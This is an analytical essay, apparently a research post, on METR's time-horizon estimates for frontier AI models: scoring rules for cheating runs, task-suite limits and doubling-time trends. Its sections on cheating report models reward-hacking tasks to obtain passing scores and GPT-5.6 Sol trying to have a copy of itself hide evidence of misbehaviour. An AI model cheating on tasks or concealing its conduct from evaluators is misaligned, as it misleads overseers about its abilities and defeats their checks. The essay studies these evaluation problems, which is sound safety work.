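METR wants to know how often the model would have succeeded if it had not cheated, and each rule for scoring cheating is in effect a guess at that rate.

The four-task toy suite shows how much the guess can matter. (The example and its arithmetic are the author's.) As before, the model always solves the 15-minute and one-hour tasks and solves the four-hour task half the time. This time it cheats in all six runs at the 16-hour task and gets a passing score each time. With the slope fixed at 1, the rules give these horizons:

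| Scoring rule | Result recorded for the 16-hour task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | 0 of 6 | 4.4 hours |
| Cheating runs dropped | none | 7.5 hours |
| Cheating counts as success | 6 of 6 | 30.5 hours |

If honest attempts at the 16-hour task would have succeeded half the time, the correct horizon would be 10.3 hours, and all three rules would be wrong. If they would always have failed, 4.4 hours would be correct. The six runs provide little evidence about which is true, because the model never seriously tried the task.

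#### Counting cheating as failure

This rule assumes that the model would have failed without cheating. That is reasonable when a model cheats only after getting stuck. But a model may also cheat because it is quicker, even though it could have done the work, and then the rule underestimates its horizon.

The best argument for the rule is that a task's length is the time people need to do the work honestly. METR knows of only one case in which a human contractor cheated the way the models do, although a few started their clocks late. If a person could find a shortcut through an eight-hour task in 20 minutes, a model that finds it has done something closer to a 20-minute task, and hasn't shown that it can do eight hours of work. A user who asked for a working program also wouldn't accept one that passes the tests without working.

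For a safety evaluation, however, the rule is less cautious. A developer deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know how capable it might be, and a model that cheats on a test may still be able to do the real work when it can't cheat.

#### Counting cheating as success

Counting successful cheating as success means assuming that the model would have solved each of those tasks without cheating. This is usually too generous, but the result can serve as a rough upper limit. METR used it this way for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where even the higher estimate was too low to cause concern. The method is much less useful when it gives a limit of more than 270 hours, which rules out almost nothing.

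The limit isn't strict, because some attempts to cheat fail. Those runs count as failures under this rule too, although the model might have succeeded without cheating.

Finding an exploit takes skill, and that skill may matter for security, but it should be measured separately. A time horizon that gives credit for it no longer describes how long a piece of work the model can complete. Some cybersecurity tasks do require the model to break into a system, and METR suggests that models might treat other tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are welcome. But o3 often seemed to recognize that its cheating was unwanted. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered no every time.

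#### Dropping the runs

Leaving out the cheating runs gives an unbiased estimate only if cheating is unrelated to how hard the task is for the model. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in two of six runs, gets stuck in the other four, and cheats whenever it is stuck. Dropping those four runs leaves two successes out of two, a 100% success rate on a task the model can do only a third of the time. Counting the four runs as successes would give the same rate.

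When the model cheats in every run at a task, the task drops out of the data. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this removed several long tasks needed to show where the model's success rate falls. Without them, the estimate rose to 71 hours and its interval became too wide to be useful.

The standard rule seems the best of the three for METR's chart because it treats every model alike and gives no credit for work the model hasn't done. But a single estimate under this rule is informative only if the other rules give similar estimates, as they did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Readers can check this if METR also publishes the results under the other rules, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

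### Comparing models that cheat at different rates

Unlike luck in the choice of tasks, the effect of the scoring rule may not cancel out at all when one compares models, because some cheat much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety benchmark that measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating probability, at 11%, and Muse Spark 1.3 had the next lowest, at 39%. The probability was 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek and 78% for Grok.

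These rates come from different tasks and would differ on METR's suite. But if the differences between models are nearly as large there, two equally able models could get quite different horizons under the standard rule only because one cheats more.

METR believes that a model's cheating rate also depends on the instructions in the scaffold and the exact wording of the task. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. METR tested various instructions on o3 in one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs each, and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and most runs still contained such a plan. These results come from a single task, and later models may follow such instructions better.

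Closing the loophole and running the task again would be more dependable, because it replaces the missing result with a real one. But GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated after METR made repairs for the TH1.1 suite. Stronger models may keep finding loopholes that the task designers missed, and each repair takes time that METR may not have before a model's release.

### What METR concluded about GPT-5.6 Sol

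METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research and development, or that it had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks. The benchmark scores are the stronger evidence. Models can cheat on these benchmarks too, but undetected cheating would normally inflate the scores. If scores that might be inflated still don't put the model far ahead, its real ability probably isn't far ahead either. This argument holds only if OpenAI shared a fair selection of results and didn't itself mark many cheating runs as failures.

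The trend is weaker evidence because it shows what to expect from a typical new model, while testing is partly meant to find out whether a model is exceptional. Also, if METR relies on the trend to judge GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, it can't later count that judgement as evidence that the trend has continued.

METR worked under the same kind of non-disclosure agreement as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible. OpenAI had avoided training the model to hide its reasoning, monitored its behaviour inside the company, and told METR about incidents. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power.

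But METR also warned that it might become more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR also saw it reason at length about the test environment. METR said an outside evaluator can't rule out concealment with the usual tests before release, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

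The standard rule lowers the estimated time horizon by counting detected cheating as failure, but cheating that METR misses raises it because those runs count as successes. If a later model cheated just as often but hid it better, its estimated horizon would be longer and the gap between the scoring rules would shrink. The smaller gap would make the estimate look more reliable, even though it would be less accurate.

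## Measurements near the limit of the task suite in 2026

A task suite can only measure a model's time horizon if the model fails some of the tasks. Without failures, the results put a lower bound on the horizon but no upper bound. As models improve, their remaining failures are increasingly on the longest tasks, and METR has few of these, so eventually a handful of results determine where the fitted curve crosses 50% success.

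### How far the original suite could reach

While evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR first tested how long a horizon its original 170 tasks could legitimately measure. It used a composite agent, which it gave the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. The composite's horizon was about ten hours, almost four times as long as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, or 15 hours and 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR concluded from this that the suite wasn't saturated, although models failed relatively few of its tasks.

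No real agent came close to the composite. Choosing the best agent after seeing the results also selects for luck. Suppose ten agents each have a 20% chance of solving a task, and each makes six attempts. On average, the best of the ten will succeed in about 47% of its attempts (author's arithmetic), so the composite looks more than twice as good at this task as any of the agents is. METR doubts that anyone could build an agent that performs nearly as well as the composite with only one attempt per task.

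This bias matters less for METR's purpose than cheating does. If an agent has solved a task honestly even once, the task is solvable, and a better agent might solve it every time. But the composite may also include successful cheating on tasks that nobody can solve as intended, in which case it would overstate the suite's real limit.

The test also doesn't measure how precise a ten-hour estimate would be. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at less than half the composite's, yet the upper end of its interval was over 20 hours. The suite could still produce a central estimate for this model, but it had too few difficult tasks to give a useful upper limit.

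METR's forecast suggested that it would soon need a larger suite. In the same report, METR calculated a deliberately high projection for OpenAI's models, with a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. This exceeded the composite's ten hours on the full suite.

### GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6

METR introduced the larger TH1.1 suite on January 29, 2026. In its February progress report, METR explained that most of the tasks that determined the original estimates had taken contractors eight hours or less, so it needed much longer ones.

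METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart on February 4, and GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on February 20. It first estimated time horizons of about six and a half hours for both OpenAI models and about 14 and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6. All three estimates predate the March 3 correction, which reduced the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 to 11 hours and 59 minutes. In April, Lee described the corrected figure as twice GPT-5.2's, which would put GPT-5.2 at about six hours.

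These seem to have been ordinary tests of public models. GPT-5.2 had been out for almost two months when METR added it, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation report on any of the three. Readers therefore have less to check the estimates against than they did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for which METR described the token budget, the faulty tasks and the effect of cheating in one place. METR later examined Claude Opus 4.6's estimate closely in its March note on modelling assumptions, but it gave the two OpenAI models less attention.

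The first published estimates were 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 870 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. AGI Progress Journal, a personal blog, suggested from this gap that Anthropic had made a specific breakthrough in architecture or training that OpenAI had not matched. But the blog also calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 was only 1.43 standard deviations above the trend. It called this normal variation, which would not need a breakthrough to explain it.

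Claude Opus 4.6's much shorter horizon on METR's private tasks is another reason for doubt. If GPT-5.2's horizon on those tasks is within 10% of its horizon on the full suite, as it is for most models, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 would shrink from a factor of two to between 1.1 and 1.3 (author's arithmetic). Most of the lead would then come from the five public RE-Bench tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 may still be considerably better than GPT-5.2. Lee seems right to conclude that it is better than earlier models, but that nobody can say by how much because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The corrected interval for its time horizon runs from five to 66 hours. The lower end is slightly below GPT-5.2's central estimate, and the upper end is about eleven times that estimate.

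### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour warning

On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March. It estimated the model's time horizon to be "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR had corrected its fitting method by then, so the earlier error does not affect this estimate. Anthropic probably gave METR access before the release, since METR tested an early version.

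METR's "at least 16 hours" must refer to its best estimate, the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%, rather than to a guaranteed minimum. The interval around that estimate starts at about eight hours, so a true horizon of ten hours is still consistent with METR's data.

METR added a warning to its chart on the same day: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person that long. TH1.1 had been out for 99 days by then (author's arithmetic).

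An example shows why five tasks are too few. The table gives the success rates the logistic curve predicts for models with horizons of 8.5, 16 and 55 hours, which are the lower end, the estimate and the upper end for Claude Mythos Preview. It assumes a slope *β* of 0.6, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons imply. (The example and its arithmetic are the author's.)

| Human task time | Horizon of 8.5 hours | Horizon of 16 hours | Horizon of 55 hours |
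|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 8 hours | 51% | 60% | 76% |
| 24 hours | 35% | 44% | 62% |

The 55-hour horizon is more than three times as long as the 16-hour horizon, but the two models' success rates on eight-hour tasks differ by only 16 percentage points. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If we treat the five longest as 24-hour tasks and the other 26 as eight-hour tasks, the model with the 55-hour horizon would solve only about five more of the 31 than the model with the 16-hour horizon, which would solve about three more than the model with the 8.5-hour horizon.

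A difference of five tasks could easily come from the choice of tasks. METR's bootstrap omits any given task family from about 37% of its draws. If the five longest tasks belong to different families, a draw contains about three of them on average, some more than once.

Near the limit of the task suite, the upper end of a model's interval depends on which few long tasks it fails and how often it fails shorter ones, so it need not rise steadily with ability. This may explain why the upper end is 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview but 66 for Claude Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview has the longer estimated horizon. The lower figure doesn't mean METR has ruled out horizons for Mythos Preview that remain possible for Opus 4.6.

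#### Would the 80% horizon help?

The 80% horizon seems to avoid the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, well within the range of METR's task lengths, and a model would have to be much stronger for its 80% horizon to exceed the longest tasks.

In November 2025, METR expected the 80% horizon of the next models to be about a quarter of their 50% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio is closer to a tenth. This may be partly because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. METR found that other reasonable curves gave 80% horizons up to twice as long for recent models.

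The suite has enough tasks near the 80% horizon, but the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Publishing the success rate for each range of task lengths would still be useful, because these rates require no assumption about the curve and remain meaningful when the 50% horizon is beyond the range the suite can measure. But they don't show how the model would do on tasks longer than those in the suite.

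#### What the limit means for safety evaluations

METR's safety conclusion for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on the model's interval being below 20 hours and on most reasonable projections staying below that level for the following six months. METR's examples of work that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours included rebuilding a Flash game by playing it, writing an efficient solver for a complicated form of tic-tac-toe, and running a language model on machines that may break down.

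METR could no longer make this argument from the interval alone, because the upper ends for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview were around three times the 20-hour level. This doesn't show that either model is dangerous. METR had also argued that agents do worse in messy real-world work than on its tasks, and that a model speeding up AI research tenfold would have to do nearly all the engineering with little oversight. But METR now had to rely more on these other arguments, because the time horizon no longer ruled out much.

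### Between May and November

METR added no more models to its chart between May 8 and early September. Its dashboard lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon estimate. METR says readers shouldn't treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, because METR has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it is confident in.

That policy is sensible, but it makes gaps in the chart hard to interpret. A model may be missing because METR didn't have time to test it, or because METR tested it and found the result too uncertain to publish. The second reason applies mostly to very strong models, so the chart could appear to level off when models become too capable for the suite to measure. The lack of new records that summer is therefore not a sign that progress had slowed.

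METR published only one result in this period, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not consider it a robust measurement because it depended so much on how cheating was scored (METR, 2026).

METR also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic. Its list of reports gives the date as September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model, but gives no horizon. TH1.1 was still METR's current suite at the start of that month. If METR used it for this evaluation, its warning would apply to any estimate above 16 hours. Without a published horizon, the evaluation is little evidence of how long a task the model could do, and it doesn't justify adding a point to the trend.

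METR had meanwhile proposed ways of assessing risk that don't need a time horizon. It wants to study incidents inside AI companies, whether training might hide signs of worse misbehaviour, whether a company's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. These studies would address dangers more directly than a task suite does. A time horizon can only provide evidence that a model lacks the ability to cause harm, and that evidence is strongest when the horizon is short.

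But these studies require much more cooperation from developers. Outsiders can run a public model on a fixed set of tasks without the developer's help, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen, but they need a company's help to examine its internal incidents. Replacing the time horizon with this kind of evidence would therefore make METR more dependent on the companies it evaluates.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

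On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next round of measurements, which used the new TH2 tasks. They tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Models did worse on the added tasks that require judgment than on programming tasks.

The best-known result is for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. This figure is rough and third-hand, since Faisal took it from The Information and gives neither an exact horizon nor a confidence interval. Faisal also reports that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

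"Can finish" is also too strong if the figure is a 50% horizon. If a work week is 40 hours and the slope of the curve is again 0.6, the model's 80% horizon would be about four hours (author's arithmetic). An employer who gave the model a week-long project would still need someone to check whether the result worked.

#### How long the tasks need to be

METR could not have measured a 40-hour horizon with TH1.1, whose longest task takes 30 hours. With a slope of 0.6, a model with that horizon would be expected to succeed 54% of the time even on the longest task. METR would see many failures, but successes would outnumber them at every task length.

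Adding a few 40-hour tasks would not be enough. To find the point where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR also needs tasks that are clearly too difficult for it, and a flat curve puts these far away. The next table shows how often a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on longer tasks if its slope were 0.6 or 1. (All arithmetic here is the author's.)

| Human task time | Success rate, slope 0.6 | Success rate, slope 1 |
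|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (one work week) | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours (two weeks) | 40% | 33% |
| 160 hours (four weeks) | 30% | 20% |
| 400 hours (ten weeks) | 20% | 9% |

With the flatter slope, METR would need tasks of about ten work weeks before the model failed four times out of five. Timing people on such tasks would be extremely expensive, because three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks would take 36,000 hours, or about 18 years of one person's full-time work, not counting attempts that people abandon. Long projects are also harder to keep self-contained, because over ten weeks a person would normally ask questions, consult colleagues and revise the goal.

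A developer of such a suite therefore has to estimate how long many of the tasks take humans. Newsroom America describes the new tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer", and Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people. Estimates were already common for the long tasks in TH1.1.

If these estimates are as accurate as METR's earlier ones, which were mostly within a factor of four, a task labelled as 40 hours could plausibly take from 10 to 160 hours. An error shared by all the estimates would distort the measured horizon more. If researchers overestimated the length of every long task by a factor of two, a true horizon of 20 hours would appear as 40.

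There is little evidence on whether such a shared error would make the estimates too high or too low. METR's staff can check an estimate for a two-hour task by having someone do the task, but they can't easily do this for a ten-week project. People who plan long software projects are often badly wrong about how long the work will take.

#### Whether longer tasks are harder for models

It is also unclear whether human time still predicts difficulty for tasks this long. Fithian found a plateau between two and 30 minutes, which shows that human time doesn't always predict difficulty. His results can't answer the question for TH2, because they come from a suite with no task longer than 30 hours.

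A task can take a person 100 hours because each step depends on the one before, or because it involves a lot of similar work. METR tries to exclude tasks that people could divide up. Still, writing a large program to a clear specification may take a long time mainly because people read and type slowly, and it may be little harder for a model than writing a shorter one. If many of the new tasks are like this, tasks beyond some length will stop getting much harder for models. A slight improvement in a model could then raise its horizon from 10 hours to 40, just as a small change in success rates could move GPT-4's estimate by several minutes.

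A horizon fitted mostly to shorter tasks could instead be too long. Models may lose track of projects that would take a person hundreds of hours, and eight-hour tasks would not reveal this. Success rates would then drop more sharply at some length than the logistic curve allows.

Plots of success against task length would help to distinguish these cases. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside such plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to diagnostics for their time horizons. The most informative plot for GPT-6 Astra would show how often it succeeds on tasks shorter than a week, about a week long and several weeks long. If its success rate fell steadily across all three groups, results on both shorter and longer tasks would support a horizon of about a week. If the rate hardly changed, the horizon would depend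 mainly on the shape METR assumed for the curve.

Even a well-supported horizon on TH2 would not be directly comparable with Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours on TH1.1. Some of the 2.5-fold increase from 16 to 40 hours between the two models may come from the new tasks, as GPT-5's rise between TH1 and TH1.1 probably did. A fair comparison requires running an older model on TH2. Claude Opus 4.6 would be a good choice, because METR knows more about how its estimate changes with different tasks and methods than it does for any other model near the limit.

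## Single estimates read against the long-term trend

METR compares each new estimate with a line through the earlier ones. It calls a model close to the line "on trend" and takes this as a sign that nothing unusual has happened. In November 2025, it also extended the trend by six months to put an upper limit on what OpenAI might build. But METR has published doubling times ranging from 89 to 207 days, depending on the tasks and years it included, so whether a model is on trend can depend on which doubling time is used.

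### How METR fits the line

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by ordinary least squares. This method makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points as small as possible:

$$\ln h = a + b\,x, \qquad D = \frac{\ln 2}{b}$$

Here *h* is a model's 50% horizon, *x* is its release date in days, *a* sets the height of the line, *b* is its slope and *D* is the doubling time. The release date is the day the developer first announced the model publicly. A slope of 0.00335 per day gives a doubling time of 207 days.

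METR fits the trend line only to models that were the best of their time. Its January 2026 table includes 17 of these on the old tasks and 11 on the new ones. A preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a horizon of 39 minutes, as tdko noted, when o3's was already about 90, so it doesn't affect the trend. This is sensible for measuring how fast the best models improve, but if two models are equally able, the one whose horizon METR happens to overestimate is more likely to set a record and enter the fit. The newest estimates are the noisiest, so this probably makes recent growth look slightly too fast.

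A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which speeds up until it reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than either. METR has seen no slowdown, so it doesn't fit a curve that levels off. The early part of such a curve also looks exponential, and small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

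A single estimate can sometimes count against a proposed curve. When GPT-5 came out, a commenter under tdko's posts called its 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a forecast from earlier that year in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The forecast's curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. The commenter was right about that date, since the best 80% horizon METR had published by then was about half an hour. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the forecast. GPT-5's estimate could rule out a curve that was eight times too high at one date, but it was a poor guide to when models would reach four hours.

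A new estimate can change the slope more when the fit includes fewer models. Suppose a record-setting model appears every 100 days and horizons double every 200 days, except that the newest model's horizon is twice what this trend predicts. The fitted doubling time falls from 200 days to about 192 with 17 models in the fit, and to about 156 with six (author's arithmetic). A single estimate can therefore shift a trend fitted to the last year or two much more than the trend since 2019.

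### From 207 days to 89

The table gives METR's doubling times for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals in brackets where METR published them. The author calculated the last column. A dash means the sources discussed here give no figure.

| Data | Models released | Doubling time, days | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 (166–240) | 3.4 times |
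| TH1, January 2026 table | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| TH1.1, with TH1 values for models before 2023 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 | 3.6 times |
| TH1 | from 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| TH1.1 | from 2023 | 131 (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| TH1 | from 2024 | 109 | 10 times |
| TH1.1 | from 2024 | 89 | 17 times |
| November 2026 results, reported by Faisal | – | about 110 (3.6 months) | 10 times |

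On the old tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 includes the long-run value of 196 days, so those results are compatible with no speed-up. On the new tasks, the whole interval is below 196 days. METR's new set of tasks, which lowered the GPT-4 estimates and raised GPT-5's, therefore made the case for a speed-up considerably stronger. This is hard to see in the fit since 2019 because its doubling time did not change. The trend only became slightly less straight, as one would expect if growth had sped up.

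The evidence looks strongest for models since 2024, but METR gives no intervals for those fits, which include the fewest models. The starting years were also chosen after the fact, and a line that starts in 2024 because growth looked rapid from then on will show rapid growth. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a LessWrong post about the January revision, nevertheless interprets the new estimates as showing that growth rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 110 days, a more cautious figure than METR's own 89. The post predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizable share of computing spending.

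The November figure is not enough to show whether that has begun. The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days since 2024 on TH1.1 and almost the same as the 109 days on TH1. Kinniment and colleagues used new tasks, and the change from TH1 to TH1.1 alone had shifted the doubling time by 20 days, so a difference of this size between suites is weak evidence about the models.

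Other parts of the method matter less. Kwa and colleagues got about the same slope with different task weights and a different regression, and the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost as fast as the 50% horizon. METR calculated its January doubling times before it corrected its curve-fitting in March, so the recent ones are probably a little too short. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by about an eighth of a doubling (author's arithmetic).

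ErnestScribbler tried different ways of treating the human task times, and each changed the doubling time by less than 10%. He could not test whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks are longer than recorded relative to the short ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is about five times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. If typical contractors needed twice the recorded time for five-hour tasks but the recorded time for one-hour tasks, the ratio would be about ten.

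A separate benchmark shows a similar growth rate but much longer horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's idea to a set of machine learning problems, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months (about 146 days) between June 2023 and February 2026, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.8 months. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days. But GPT-5's horizon on WeirdML is 14.5 hours, four times METR's higher estimate, and Claude Opus 4.6's is 37.7 hours, three times METR's. Kwa and colleagues found a larger difference in growth rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to open-source programs. Counting models from 2024, horizons doubled in about 70 days on those tasks and in 143 days on METR's own. They suspect that the time labels, which are meant for maintainers who know the code, understate how long outsiders need for the easier repairs.

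Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of slope. Starting from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the time horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) in April 2028 if it doubled every 207 days, and in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days (author's arithmetic).

### What counts as on trend

Kwa and colleagues placed o3 above the long-term trend. If time horizons had kept doubling every 7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, o3's would have been about 66 minutes (author's arithmetic), but METR measured 94 minutes on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 0.006 probability of a result this far from the trend if the trend still held. Giving credit for partial success did not change the finding.

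That probability is less impressive given that there were 12 frontier models. The chance that at least one of them would be this far off the trend is about 7% (author's arithmetic). But o3 was among the newest, where a speed-up would show up first. Kwa and colleagues seem right to say only that growth *may* have been faster in 2024 and early 2025.

METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an on-trend improvement over GPT-5. Its horizon of two hours and 42 minutes fell between the predictions of the 7-month trend and the more recent 4-month trend. It was inside the 95% intervals of both, so it can't show which trend is right.

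A single estimate can be consistent with doubling times of both 7 months and 4 months. Suppose both trend lines pass through Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes in February 2025. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 7-month line predicts 137 minutes and the 4-month line about 257. METR's interval for the model, 75 to 350 minutes, contains both. If we allow an error of a factor of two in either direction, any horizon from about 70 minutes to eight and a half hours would have fitted at least one of the trends (author's arithmetic).

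The two predictions diverge slowly, differing by a factor of two after about 300 days and a factor of four after about 600. With the same allowance for error, a model that exactly matched one prediction would begin to contradict the other after ten months, and a model halfway between them would fit both for 20 months (author's arithmetic). These times are somewhat too long, because unusually hard or easy tasks affect the trend line as well as the new model's estimate. By then METR would have measured several more models, and a trend line through all of them would be better evidence than any single estimate.

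METR could spot a dangerous jump without choosing between the two trends. A true horizon of 20 hours would have been far above both, and the upper end of the confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below six hours. Calling the model "on trend" was therefore sound, provided readers did not take it to mean that progress was continuing at a known rate.

### Doubling times from neighbouring models

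Readers often compare a new model with the one before it instead. Two horizons *h*₁ and *h*₂ of models released *d* days apart imply a doubling time of

$$D = \frac{d}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

The next table applies this to the models METR evaluated in 2025. All the doubling times are the author's arithmetic.

| Models | Horizons used | Days apart | Minutes | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
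| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | TH1 | 51 | 56 to 94 | 68 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | TH1 | 113 | 94 to 138 | 204 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 113 | 121 to 214 | 137 days |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1, first published | 104 | 137 to 162 | 430 days |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1, January 2026 table | 104 | 138 to 173 | 319 days |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that progress was three times as fast as the long-run trend in the spring of 2025 and less than half as fast as the trend in the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes, five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the estimates for those two models would imply that the horizon doubles in a week.

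Comparisons between single estimates do not establish the pace of AI progress. The same step, from o3 to GPT-5, fits the 7-month doubling trend on the old tasks and is close to the 4-month trend on the new ones. Over the 104 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 7-month pace would multiply the horizon by 1.42 and a 4-month pace by 1.81, which is 27% more (author's arithmetic). Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by 34% when METR ran it on the same tasks in a different evaluation system, which is more than the gap between the two paces.

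Doubling times are steadier when calculated from models released further apart. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the implied doubling time is 115 days on the old tasks and 113 on the new ones (author's arithmetic). The agreement is partly luck, because the comparison uses only two models and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is very uncertain. A true horizon of three and a half hours would give a doubling time of 143 days on the old tasks, and a horizon of six and a half hours would make it 98. Both are well under the long-term trend of seven months. The pace would be slower than that trend only if the true horizon were near the bottom of METR's interval, which is 110 minutes.

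At least some of the speed-up after early 2025 seems to be real, or at any rate not a product of the nearly flat stretch that Fithian found in the scale between two and 30 minutes. Horizons can double quickly in that stretch without the models improving any faster, and a trend that starts with GPT-4 in 2023 includes it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes, and the doubling time over the following nine months was still under four months.

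The same problem affects forecasts that start from one model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January 2026 forecast that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance of exceeding 15 hours and a 20% chance of exceeding 40. She had started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run pace would have given slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised that in case growth had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 was then estimated at about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast much too conservative. She was also right to warn against taking the 12 hours literally, because at the long-run pace the interval around that estimate becomes 16 to about 200 hours by the end of December (author's arithmetic), and at the lower end her original forecast would be a little high.

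Lee concludes that nobody knows whether the acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. Claude Mythos Preview set off renewed excitement in May, when people on X suggested that AI was "taking off", according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. If the model was two months newer than Claude Opus 4.6, the rise in time horizon from 12 hours to 16 implies doubling in about five months (author's arithmetic), which is slower than the trend since 2024. But METR put the horizon at "at least" 16 hours, so the real pace may have been faster, and the comparison can't support a claim of either a take-off or a slowdown.

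### Release dates and unreleased models

Another objection is that the trend might reflect developers' release schedules as much as their progress. The date of each point depends on when developers let outsiders test the model and when they let the public use it.

METR plots models by announcement date, so a slow evaluation does not change the slope of the trend. For example, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025 but plotted it at its November release. A constant delay between building and releasing a model doesn't change the slope either, because it moves every point by the same amount.

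If the delay between developing a model and releasing it grows, the public trend will be slower than the true one. Suppose the horizon doubles three times in a year of releases, or once every 122 days. If developers held the first model back for 30 days and the last for 90, the work behind those three doublings took only 305 days, and the true doubling time was 102 days (author's arithmetic). The public trend would also miss models that a company never releases.

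thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes the objection in this stronger form. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The post accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos, but says that unreleased models rule out this reading. Its evidence comes from METR's own investigation of Anthropic, which ended in October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to results from models Anthropic had not yet released. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included the unreleased models.

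The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is modest, and most of the acceleration was already visible without the extra models. The objection is correct in principle, but it made little difference for this developer and this index. The result also doesn't directly measure time horizons. Outsiders can't check it because, according to Infobae, before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

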